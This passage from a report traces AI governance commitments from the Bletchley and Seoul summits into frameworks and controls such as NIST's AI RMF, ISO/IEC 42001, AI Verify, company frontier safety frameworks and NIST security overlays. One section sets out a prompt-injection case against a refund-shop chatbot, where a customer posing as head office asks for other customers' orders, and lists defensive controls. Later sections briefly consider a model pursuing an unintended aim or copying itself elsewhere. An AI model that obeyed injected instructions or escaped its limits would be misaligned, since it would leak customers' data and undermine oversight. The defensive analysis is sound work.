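One way to trace a summit commitment to a company's controls is through frameworks that any organisation can use. The table below links each step to the one above it and labels the link with a type from NIST's supportive style. The type "example of" means that a step is one of several possible ways to support the one above.

| Step | Link to the step above | What it adds | What drops out |
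|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, Measure 2.6: evaluate the system regularly for safety risks | Supports (example of) | Repeated evaluation, and proof that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance | The frontier developer, severe risk, cooperation between governments |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4: verification and validation | Supports (example of) | Written test methods and criteria that an auditor can inspect | Safety as the reason for testing |
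| AI Verify, checks under "Safety" | Supports (example of) | Numbered checks, each with an answer on file | Technical tests of the model |
| The company's record | None, because it is evidence and not a requirement | Names, dates and results | Any mention of the commitment it serves |

Most of the loss happens in the first step, when the commitment is mapped to the AI RMF. The framework is for any organisation, so the mapping loses the commitment's focus on frontier developers. It also loses the focus on severe risk, because each organisation decides which safety risks apply and how much of them it will tolerate. A mapper can recover some of this through the Generative AI Profile, whose twelve risks include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cooperation between governments is harder to recover, because the framework's outcomes are written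 for single organisations.

The ISO control makes the trace easier to check. Under A.6.2.4, a company must define and document its methods for verifying and validating an AI system, and specify criteria for their use. But the company could satisfy the control with tests of accuracy or speed alone. An auditor would have little basis for objecting unless the company's own risk assessment had identified a safety problem that the tests did not cover.

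The third step has a published table, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023). Its row for Measure 2, the category that contains Measure 2.6, cites 30 items across all 11 of Singapore's principles. Only four of the items (4.2, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6) come under "Safety". The table gives item numbers without their text or relationship types, so a reader could follow the row to a check on data governance as easily as to one on safety.

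Even the four safety items don't match what the governments at Bletchley meant by testing. Singapore's original toolkit ran technical tests only for explainability, fairness and robustness, and handled safety through process checks. A trace that starts with a developer testing a dangerous model can therefore end with a company explaining how it assesses risk.

The shop with the refund chatbot could complete the whole route. Its manager evaluates the answers every week, the shop has written down the method, and it could work through the safety checks and file the score sheets. Each link is reasonable by itself, but a ministry official who followed the links upwards would count the shop's record of wrong refund answers as evidence that frontier developers test their models. The shop doesn't develop models, and nobody has checked whether its chatbot would help a customer break into a computer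 network. A frontier developer could also produce equally complete records for its own customer service bot without testing its most powerful model.

### The frontier route

A second set of documents is addressed to the companies the Declaration was about. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Others, such as NVIDIA, joined later.

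Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has eight numbered paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What each company undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, and consider outside evaluations as appropriate |
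| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing the weights of unreleased models |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| V | Keep investing in better ways of doing all this |
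| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| VII | Be open with the public about implementation, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved, if at all |

Paragraph I is integral to the Bletchley responsibility, because a developer can hardly ensure that a model is safe without assessing its risks before release. Paragraphs II to IV are examples of how to meet that responsibility, because a company could instead test its models and decide case by case, without thresholds. Outsiders would then have nothing to compare the results with. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

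This step keeps the same actor and severe risks, and turns a statement by governments into a promise by companies. It also adds an explicit duty to act on a bad result. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs, usually near a mention of outside evaluators or governments. The companies may also change their approach if they tell the public and give their reasons.

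Paragraph II also retains some of the international cooperation, since companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### From a company framework to a test result

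A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides such a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. As part of the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to publish a framework showing how they had met those commitments.

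The Seoul text partly turned existing company practice into a common promise. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, before either summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Meta's framework traces a concern that governments singled out at Bletchley, cybersecurity, down to a specific model capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's entries on the subject. The entry starts with a catastrophic outcome, in which a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. It then describes a threat scenario, in which the attack runs from entering the network to stealing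 data or demanding a ransom, and either costs much less than hiring criminals or takes very little time. The last column lists a capability that would make this possible, which is reliably solving complex hacking exercises at a professional level.

A tester can measure that capability. Meta then uses the result to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model, or release it. A report with the model's scores on the exercises and the decision that followed would come close to the evidence that the Bletchley sentence calls for. The danger is real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them.

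The link between test results and risk is still weak. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. Those standards base the level of risk on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but the company frameworks rarely explain how a score on a set of tests translates into either. Most frontier thresholds describe a situation the company wants to avoid, rather than setting an explicit limit like aviation's, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

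Meta's threshold also applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Even a dangerous Meta model might not cross the threshold if a rival's model could already carry out the attack.

### How the company frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what 12 of the frameworks commit companies to, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

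A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary approach. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 results for consistency.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company score | Score for combining the best of all 12 |
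|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is relevant to G42's third place. Judging by the last column, much of the shortfall seems to be a matter of choice, because a company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

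Several of the weakest areas coincide with things that the governments at Bletchley or the companies at Seoul had specifically mentioned:

- Loss of control: the median score for measures against it was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- Measurable thresholds: eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. Many relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful.
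- Tolerable risk: no company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.
- Outside evaluation: all 12 scored 0% for a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.
- Responsibility: the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

Companies also did little to look for risks that nobody had yet listed. Nine scored 0% on identifying these unknown risks, and the others scored no more than 10%.

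The 18% median measures how companies' written frameworks compare with a benchmark, not the share of Seoul commitments the typical company has kept. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Because they assessed only whether a commitment appears in the framework, a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly, and one that ignored its published rules could score well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model and its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

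Stelling and colleagues name six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that had promised a framework but not published one. The researchers therefore had nothing to score for these companies, and no framework through which to trace their commitments to controls. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral AI and Z.ai to publish a framework.

### Scores and commitments since then

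The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has later grades for nine companies. Its section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators, but a panel of outside experts assigned the grades and chose their own weights for the indicators. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The order of the leading companies is similar to SaferAI's, except that Google DeepMind is now ahead of Meta. The letter grades and SaferAI's percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether the frameworks have improved. SaferAI updated its ratings in the same month.

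The more important change concerns paragraph IV of the Seoul text, the promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so one company that stopped would fall behind without solving the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some make a pause depend on what competitors do.

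Anthropic's argument has some force, because a cautious company that leaves the market to reckless ones may not make anyone safer. But if each developer waits for the others, the responsibility that governments at Bletchley placed on every frontier developer applies only when all of them act. Stelling and colleagues raise a related problem: when thresholds depend on rivals' products, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest.

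The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain such changes publicly. Anthropic explained its reasons for version 3 at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and no longer promised external tests of its safeguards. An earlier Google DeepMind framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to check.

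### Which route preserves more

| Part of the Bletchley commitment | General route | Frontier route |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer as actor | Lost at the first step | Kept for companies that signed at Seoul |
| Severe risk | Lost unless the company adds it | Kept, with thresholds that each company sets |
| Testing and evaluation | Becomes documented validation and process checks | Kept as tests of dangerous capabilities |
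| Acting on the result | Depends on the company's own risk tolerance | Part of the Seoul promise, but weaker in recent frameworks |
| Cooperation between governments | Lost | Partly kept through advice from home governments and information sharing |
| Evidence that an outsider can check | Audited records of a process | Published frameworks and some test results, with few independent audits |

The frontier route preserves more of what the governments said. It covers the actor and the risks they had in mind, and it leads to tests that could reveal those risks. The general route is stronger only in the last row, which matters a good deal to an auditor because an ISO certificate involves an outside body that inspects records, whereas a frontier developer usually decides how far outsiders may check its work.

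The cooperation row should be read with caution. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for commitments to share information with governments and other companies, but seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies still define thresholds for the same risk in different ways, so a government can't easily tell whether one developer's limit is stricter than another's.

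A developer can use the two routes together. Seoul paragraph VI commits companies to assigning sufficient resources to safety, but most of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues read were vague about resources or didn't mention them. General risk standards call for these resources and for assessing whether existing safeguards work. The company frameworks cover matters that those standards seldom mention, such as third-party stress tests and an early screening test that triggers a fuller evaluation. A developer could take the list of things to test from its frontier framework and run the tests under the documented procedures of its ISO management system. The resulting record would show what the company tested and that it followed a stable process.

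### Does a shared heading mean shared content?

West, Hubbard and Friedman at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law took a broader approach to linking the two levels. Mitchell (2025) reported on their crosswalk analysis in *Tech group provides ‘crosswalk analysis’ of AI governance frameworks* on 10 March 2025. The analysis covers three macro-level frameworks, including the Bletchley Declaration, and three micro-level ones, including AI Verify. It compares them using the four functions of the AI RMF and examines them at different depths. The three wanted to fill a gap in the literature, especially on the technical controls in operational frameworks.

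The refund shop's trail shows that a commitment can get lost between frameworks even when they complement each other. In their executive summary, West and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are complementary, with guidance that ranges from ethical governance to risk management, system testing and formal certification. That fairly describes each document's purpose. The Declaration sets goals without saying how to meet them, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies procedures they can apply to many goals.

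The choice of grid makes such losses hard to see. Under "Measure", for example, one would place both the evaluations that the governments at Bletchley called for and Singapore's technical test for fairness. Splitting each into its parts gives a different impression:

| Part | Bletchley evaluation | AI Verify fairness test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A frontier developer | Any company that uses the toolkit |
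| Object | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | Differences in results between groups of people |
| Action | Evaluate the model | Evaluate the model |
| Evidence | Not specified | The toolkit's test results |

Both requirements call for testing a model, but they have very little else in common. A bank's test of whether its credit-scoring model treats loan applicants fairly would not show whether a model could help with biological weapons, nor would a frontier developer's weapons test show whether its model is fair.

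Even a narrower heading may not narrow a search much. AI Verify's "Safety" items appear in 14 of the 19 rows of the crosswalk that NIST published with Singapore, including Govern 3, on diversity and inclusion in the workforce. There may be a good reason for that match, but the table doesn't include it.

Some of the most misleading matches involve technical terms. In ISO's vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of a risk analysis with preset criteria to decide whether a risk is tolerable. Frontier developers use "model evaluation" to mean the test, which Ziosi and colleagues place one step earlier, in risk analysis. If a crosswalk matches the two terms by keyword, a company with a full set of test scores could wrongly conclude that it has also decided whether the risk is tolerable.

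A mapper can also miss a match because the words differ. ISO's "risk treatment" corresponds to what frontier developers call "mitigations" or "safeguards", and their capability thresholds serve much the same purpose as ISO's "risk criteria". A mapper who searched only for identical headings would wrongly report gaps in both places.

West and colleagues end with seven recommendations for people who write frameworks:

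- Build on established principles.
- Address gaps around new risks, in both frontier and mainstream AI.
- Involve a wide range of stakeholders and align internationally.
- Cover the whole life cycle of AI systems.
- Anticipate technological change.
- Offer flexible guidance in tiers.
- Make documents usable, with actionable advice and without overly technical language.

They are sensible, and the Seoul commitments already follow several of them, including the one on the life cycle. The last involves a trade-off, because plain words such as "safe" and "appropriate" made the Bletchley text easy to agree on but hard to test. For someone tracing commitments, the most useful addition would be for drafters to state who must act, on what, and which record would prove it, so that mappers don't have to fill in those details.

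## Carrying cybersecurity standards over to AI

Security teams were linking broad goals to specific controls long before AI frameworks existed, and NIST is trying to reuse that work. It is adapting its list of security outcomes and its catalogue of security controls to AI without rewriting either document.

The outcomes come from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Version 2.0 has 106 subcategories under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The outcome in PR.AA-05, for example, is that an organisation has, enforces and reviews a policy on who can access what. Like the AI RMF, the CSF lets organisations choose how to achieve each outcome.

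The controls come from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which US federal agencies have to follow and many companies use by choice. It has about 1,000 controls in 20 families. The control on least privilege, AC-6, limits users and processes acting on their behalf to the access they need for their assigned tasks, according to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

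Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-6(8), an optional addition to AC-6, stops certain software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, but NIST leaves the organisation to name the software. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, fills in the blank in its *Access Control* with "any software except software explicitly documented", so an assessor can ask for the list of exceptions and check everything else.

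Tailoring means adapting a general document to a particular setting, for example by filling in its blanks. A profile tailors the CSF by selecting and ranking outcomes. An overlay tailors SP 800-53 by selecting controls, filling in their blanks and adding guidance.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST released a preliminary draft of its profile for AI on 16 December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, started from the 106 CSF subcategories and drew on published research, a public workshop and three working sessions. They considered each subcategory in three situations:

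- Secure: an organisation protects its own AI systems, including models, data, prompts and agents.
- Defend: it uses AI to improve its security, for example to sort real threats from false alarms.
- Thwart: it resists attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

The wording of the outcomes stays the same. Megas and colleagues add advice and a priority for each situation, from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational"). Where AI makes no difference, the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". They also list the SP 800-53 controls for each outcome, copied from an existing crosswalk in NIST's online catalogue. Four of the entries show how much the advice varies:

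| CSF outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Advice for protecting AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05 Access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 | AI systems may need new policies on permissions |
| PR.DS-11 Backups | 2 | 3 | 3 | Back up validated models, clean training data and configuration files |
| PR.PS-05 Unauthorised software | 2 | 2 | 1 | Restrict, isolate or forbid agents running arbitrary code |
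| PR.AA-06 Physical access | 3 | 2 | 3 | Standard practices apply |

Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective and expect organisations to change them. For example, a frontier developer might well give physical access a priority of 1 if a foreign intelligence service would like to steal its models. The draft is also written for organisations that already have a working security programme, so it is of limited use to a small firm without one.

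Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more online working sessions in April and May. In late 2026 NIST was still reviewing the comments, according to its project page, which was renamed *Cyber SI Profile* because of the September order on "super intelligence". Megas and colleagues are waiting for the revised AI RMF before including it, so companies can't yet use the profile to link the two NIST frameworks.

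### The control overlays

NIST (2026) published an outline of its first AI overlay in January 2026. It is for organisations that use predictive AI, and has two example uses: forecasting when machinery will fail and screening job applications. NIST builds the overlay in three steps:

1. It maps the attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It identifies the controls an organisation should already have, because they belong to the moderate baseline, NIST's standard set for systems whose failure would cause serious harm.
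3. It tailors the controls to the use.

Each entry in the overlay lists the stages of a model's life at which the control applies, the assumptions behind it, any tailoring and the codes of the relevant attacks. The outline has 11 sample entries and names nearly 50 more candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be additions.

NIST keeps the original wording of the control in every sample. In one, on vulnerability scanning, it fills in the blank for when the organisation scans: when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. Otherwise it adds explanation. For the control on analysing the impact of changes, it explains that a minor configuration change could alter a model's behaviour and introduce bias, so the analysis should cover the model as well as the software around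 it.

Keeping the old wording lets a company reuse its existing procedures and audit evidence. But the explanatory text in SP 800-53 is guidance, so a company could pass an assessment against the control while ignoring most of the advice about AI.

The overlays are running late. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target in its January outline to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* announced the project's new name but listed no draft after the January outline. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents are due to follow, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The shop whose refund chatbot runs on a language model therefore has no overlay to use yet.

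### From least privilege to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, describe a language model as mostly data with some code, shipped as a file of billions of these numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards, so developers need to control who can reach it. AC-6 gets there in a few steps:

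| Document | Rule or advice | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-6 | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | The original rule |
| CSF 2.0, PR.AA-05 | The access policy includes least privilege and separation of duties | A broader outcome, with AC-6 as one of 12 linked controls |
| Cyber AI Profile, PR.AA-05 | AI systems have their own permissions, and agents get only those their role requires | AI systems as a separate kind of account holder |
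| Draft overlay, AC-6 | Training pipelines, the services that run the model and monitoring agents have separate identities, and service accounts reach only specific datasets, model files and computers | Model files as something to protect |

The original rule hardly needed changing because it already covered processes as well as people. The new element is that a model can be both the thing being protected and the user. Its weights need protection from people and programs, and the model itself needs limits when it acts as an agent with access to a company's systems.

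Neither draft contains a rule specific enough to test, so the developer has to write one. It might decide that only the service running the model can read the weights, that an engineer who wants a copy needs approval from two colleagues, and that the permission expires after a day. A security manager could then review and sign the access list every month. The signed list and the log of copies would be the evidence artefacts, and the control would be an example of how to achieve AC-6.

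The training data partly determines how strictly to guard the weights. Megas and colleagues advise assuming that a model is as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can access in use. If the shop trained its chatbot on customers' emails, it would have to protect the weights as carefully as the emails.

The draft overlay has some gaps here. It lists two attack codes for AC-6, neither of which is among the five it lists for SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration. Someone who searched the samples by those five codes would find three controls, but not AC-6, which limits who can open the file. The outline also omits AC-6(8), the control on software with more privileges than its user. Such excess privileges are a problem with AI agents, which, as Megas and colleagues point out, may have data or tools that their users would not normally have. NIST may add AC-6(8) in the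 volume on agents.

### An early proposal and what followed

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed adapting cybersecurity frameworks for the most advanced models before either draft appeared. Their plan, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, came out a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. They wanted developers to have several independent layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. They illustrate this with a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence, and only one of its four safety mechanisms prevented an explosion.

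To find out which layers a developer lacks, Ee and colleagues propose three ways of organising the work:

- By function: list the activities every developer needs, such as governance and protection against insiders. These help against unknown threats too, but it is hard to tell which activities matter most or which threats they cover.
- By lifecycle: assign activities to each stage from design to monitoring after release. This encourages developers to deal with problems early, as the Secure by Design principles do, but can miss activities that belong to no single stage.
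- By threat: collect the methods attackers use and the defences against them. This leaves out any harm that has no attacker behind it.

They tried the first two on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. The commitments had gaps in risk governance, in release reviews tied to the results of risk assessments, and in monitoring and incident response after release. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with functions, since the AI RMF already provided most of the structure. Their proposals have had mixed results:

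| Proposal in 2023 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on the most important activities for frontier developers | The draft Cyber AI Profile ranks outcomes, but for all organisations and only for security |
| Write a catalogue of frontier AI controls comparable to SP 800-53 | NIST plans an overlay for AI developers but has not released a draft |
| Assign safety and security activities to each stage | The draft overlay labels its controls by stage, and NIST has a guide to secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A |
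| Expand the lists of attacks on models | NIST has a taxonomy of attacks, and OWASP has several lists of vulnerabilities |
| List the ways attackers could use models against others | NIST has draft guidance for developers on managing misuse, AI 800-1 |

The catalogue is the most important missing piece, because Ee and colleagues wanted it to cover safety as well as security. NIST (2025) has suggested, "resources pending", mapping SP 800-53 to both SP 800-218A and the draft guidance on misuse. This mapping would show developers which of their ordinary security controls also help prevent model misuse.

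### Starting from threats

OWASP, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software weaknesses, published its open-source *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* on 1 September 2026. The crosswalk starts from vulnerabilities, linking 51 of them, drawn from four lists, to controls in 25 frameworks. These frameworks include NIST and ISO documents, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* describes an earlier version with three lists: ten vulnerabilities of language models, ten of AI agents and 21 concerning data.

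One of the best-known entries is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, and the model follows them. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide for security teams, matches it with "Agent Goal Hijack" on the list for agents, because both begin with untrusted input that changes what the system does. The 51 entries therefore probably cover fewer than 51 separate problems.

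Suppose the refund shop lets its chatbot look up orders. A customer claims to be from head office and tells the chatbot to list everyone who bought something yesterday. A row for this attack could include the following links, which are illustrative and not taken from OWASP:

| Framework element | What the shop could do | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SI-10 (input validation) | Screen messages for instructions aimed at the model | Catches familiar wording but can miss new tricks |
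| SP 800-53, AC-6 (least privilege) | Let the chatbot open only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Protects other customers even if the chatbot obeys |
| SP 800-53, SI-15 (output filtering) | Block replies that contain other customers' details | Catches some leaks |
| CSF, PR.PS-04 (logging) | Keep the messages and replies | Helps the shop investigate afterwards |
| AI RMF, Measure 2.7 (security and resilience) | Test the chatbot with injected instructions and record the results | Shows whether the other measures work |
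| EU AI Act, Article 15 (cybersecurity) | Nothing, because the duty applies to high-risk systems | Does not apply |

Input validation transfers to AI less well than access control does. A web form can reject a postcode with the wrong number of characters, but a chatbot has to accept ordinary sentences, including those that carry an attacker's instructions. Megas and colleagues similarly note that an AI search by meaning is harder to restrict than a conventional database query, which allows tight control over what comes back. A shop running a chatbot would do better to rely on AC-6 (least privilege), which limits what the chatbot can do even when it follows an attacker's instructions.

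A mapping can also start from a requirement such as AC-6 and list the attacks it helps against, as security researchers have done for conventional attacks. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links the control to techniques such as stealing passwords from an operating system, and labels the relationship "Protects". This is useful to a company that already has the control and wants to know what it defends against, while OWASP's approach is more useful to a team that has just learned of an attack and needs a defence.

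A crosswalk that starts from threats also gives a reason for every row, which many AI RMF crosswalks don't. But a threat list covers only the attacks its compilers knew about, and it doesn't lead naturally to requirements such as Govern 3, on workforce diversity. A company that mapped only from OWASP's vulnerabilities could defend well against each of them and still miss large parts of the AI RMF. If it worked only from the AI RMF, it could fill in every row without testing for prompt injection.

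### Harm without an attacker

The shop's original problem was that its chatbot invented refund policies. Nobody had attacked it, stolen data or misused a password. Every control in the prompt injection table could work perfectly and the chatbot could still invent a policy.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, distinguish AI security, which protects a system from threats such as intrusion and theft, from AI safety, which prevents the system from harming people through its own operation. They say a security vulnerability is present in the software from the start, whereas a safety hazard can emerge years later as the model's use or society's expectations change. They therefore recommend separate processes for security and safety within a single risk management programme.

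Security standards usually aim to keep information confidential, accurate and available. They cover more than attackers. SP 800-53, for instance, has controls for power failures and overheating, though these too are failures of protection. NIST limits the AI overlays to the same three goals, and Megas and colleagues exclude anything beyond cybersecurity from their profile.

NIST's draft overlay can miss bias that a model learns from authentic data. Suppose a company screens job applications, which is NIST's own example, using a model trained on its past hiring decisions. Those decisions favoured men, and the model learns to do the same. The data is authentic, the weights are secure and only authorised staff use the system. The overlay mentions bias as a possible effect of changing a configuration, but no configuration has changed here. Its entry on quality metrics would keep a substandard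 model out of use, but the metrics it suggests concern resistance to known attacks. The company needs a test of the model's decisions, like the fairness test in AI Verify.

A more capable model could also pursue an aim its developer never intended. Access control can help because it limits what the model can reach, whatever its aim. Much of the advice in the Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, also applies whatever the model's aim. For incidents involving AI, the Profile suggests reducing the model's access, finding the fault in the logs and restoring an earlier version. It also recommends human approval or policy checks before an AI system changes a network. A company can do all this without knowing whether an attacker or a flaw in training caused the problem.

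| Safeguard | Attacker takes over the model | Model pursues the wrong aim | Chatbot invents a refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Restricted access to weights | Prevents theft or tampering | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere | No effect |
| Logs | Help to trace the attack | May reveal what the model did | Give the manager conversations to check |
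| Human approval of actions | Can stop a harmful action | Can stop one that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Helps only if someone reads each answer first |
| Restoring an earlier model | Removes tampering | Helps if the earlier model lacked the fault | Helps if the earlier model answered correctly |

Shared safeguards work best when harm comes from a model doing something it has no permission to do. They are much weaker when the harm comes from the model's normal work, such as answering refund questions or making hiring decisions. A model that pursues the wrong aim could cause either kind of harm, and might do so within its permissions for a long time before anyone noticed.

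Crosswalks can include these shared safeguards without treating security as proof of safety. Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, on safety, includes showing that a system can fail safely, and SI-17, a candidate for NIST's overlay, covers fail-safe procedures. "Supports (example of)" would be a fair label for that link, but "equal" would be wrong because Measure 2.6 also requires the organisation to evaluate the system for safety risks. An organisation can have a procedure for shutting down the chatbot without knowing how often it gives customers the wrong answer.

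## Comparing many frameworks through a common one

A bank with branches in several countries might want to compare 25 frameworks, as many as OWASP's crosswalk covers. Comparing every pair directly would take 300 crosswalks, because n frameworks form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

The bank can avoid most of this work by picking one of the 25 frameworks as a hub and mapping the others to it. That takes 24 crosswalks, or n − 1 for n frameworks.

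| Frameworks | Direct crosswalks | Crosswalks through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 25 | 300 | 24 |

A 26th framework would need 25 new crosswalks if every pair were compared directly, but only one if it were mapped to the hub. However, nobody has directly compared the 276 pairs that don't include the hub, so the bank has to use each framework's link to the hub to infer how the two in a pair are related.

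### The AI RMF as a hub

NIST's public list of crosswalks makes the AI RMF a hub. The 13 documents on it come from governments, standards bodies, companies and a university:

| Provider | What the crosswalk links to the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| NIST | AI Verify; the OECD principles with the proposed EU AI Act and two US documents; a draft of ISO/IEC 23894, since superseded |
| INCITS, the US standards committee | ISO/IEC 23894 (revised), ISO/IEC 42005, and ISO 5338 with 5339 |
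| IMDA, Singapore | AI Verify, linked to the Generative AI Profile |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, in two documents |
| TTA, a Korean standards body | Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| BSA, a software industry group | BSA's own framework for trust in AI |
| University of California, Berkeley | The university's own taxonomy of trustworthiness |

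A company that follows the Korean guidebook and plans to expand into Japan could use two of these crosswalks to roughly compare the two countries' guidance, although the list has no direct crosswalk between them.

NIST requires a listed crosswalk to link the AI RMF to a resource that is free online, reflect the AI RMF accurately, and not advertise a product or service. It evidently applies the first condition loosely, since the list includes crosswalks to standards that ISO sells. The second condition covers only the AI RMF, not the resource mapped to it. Staff check each submission against the conditions, but a listing does not imply endorsement or full coverage.

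The crosswalks also map to the AI RMF at different levels of detail, from whole functions down to the individual suggested actions in IMDA's 2025 table. To compare two frameworks through the AI RMF, a reader has to group the finer entries to match the coarser ones, which loses detail.

### Why terms come first

Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST published a crosswalk of terms in April 2024 and a crosswalk of concepts five months later. The first, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, puts definitions side by side and notes where one document has none:

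| Term | AI RMF | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | Not harming people's lives, bodies or property; the principle also includes accuracy, reliability and robustness |
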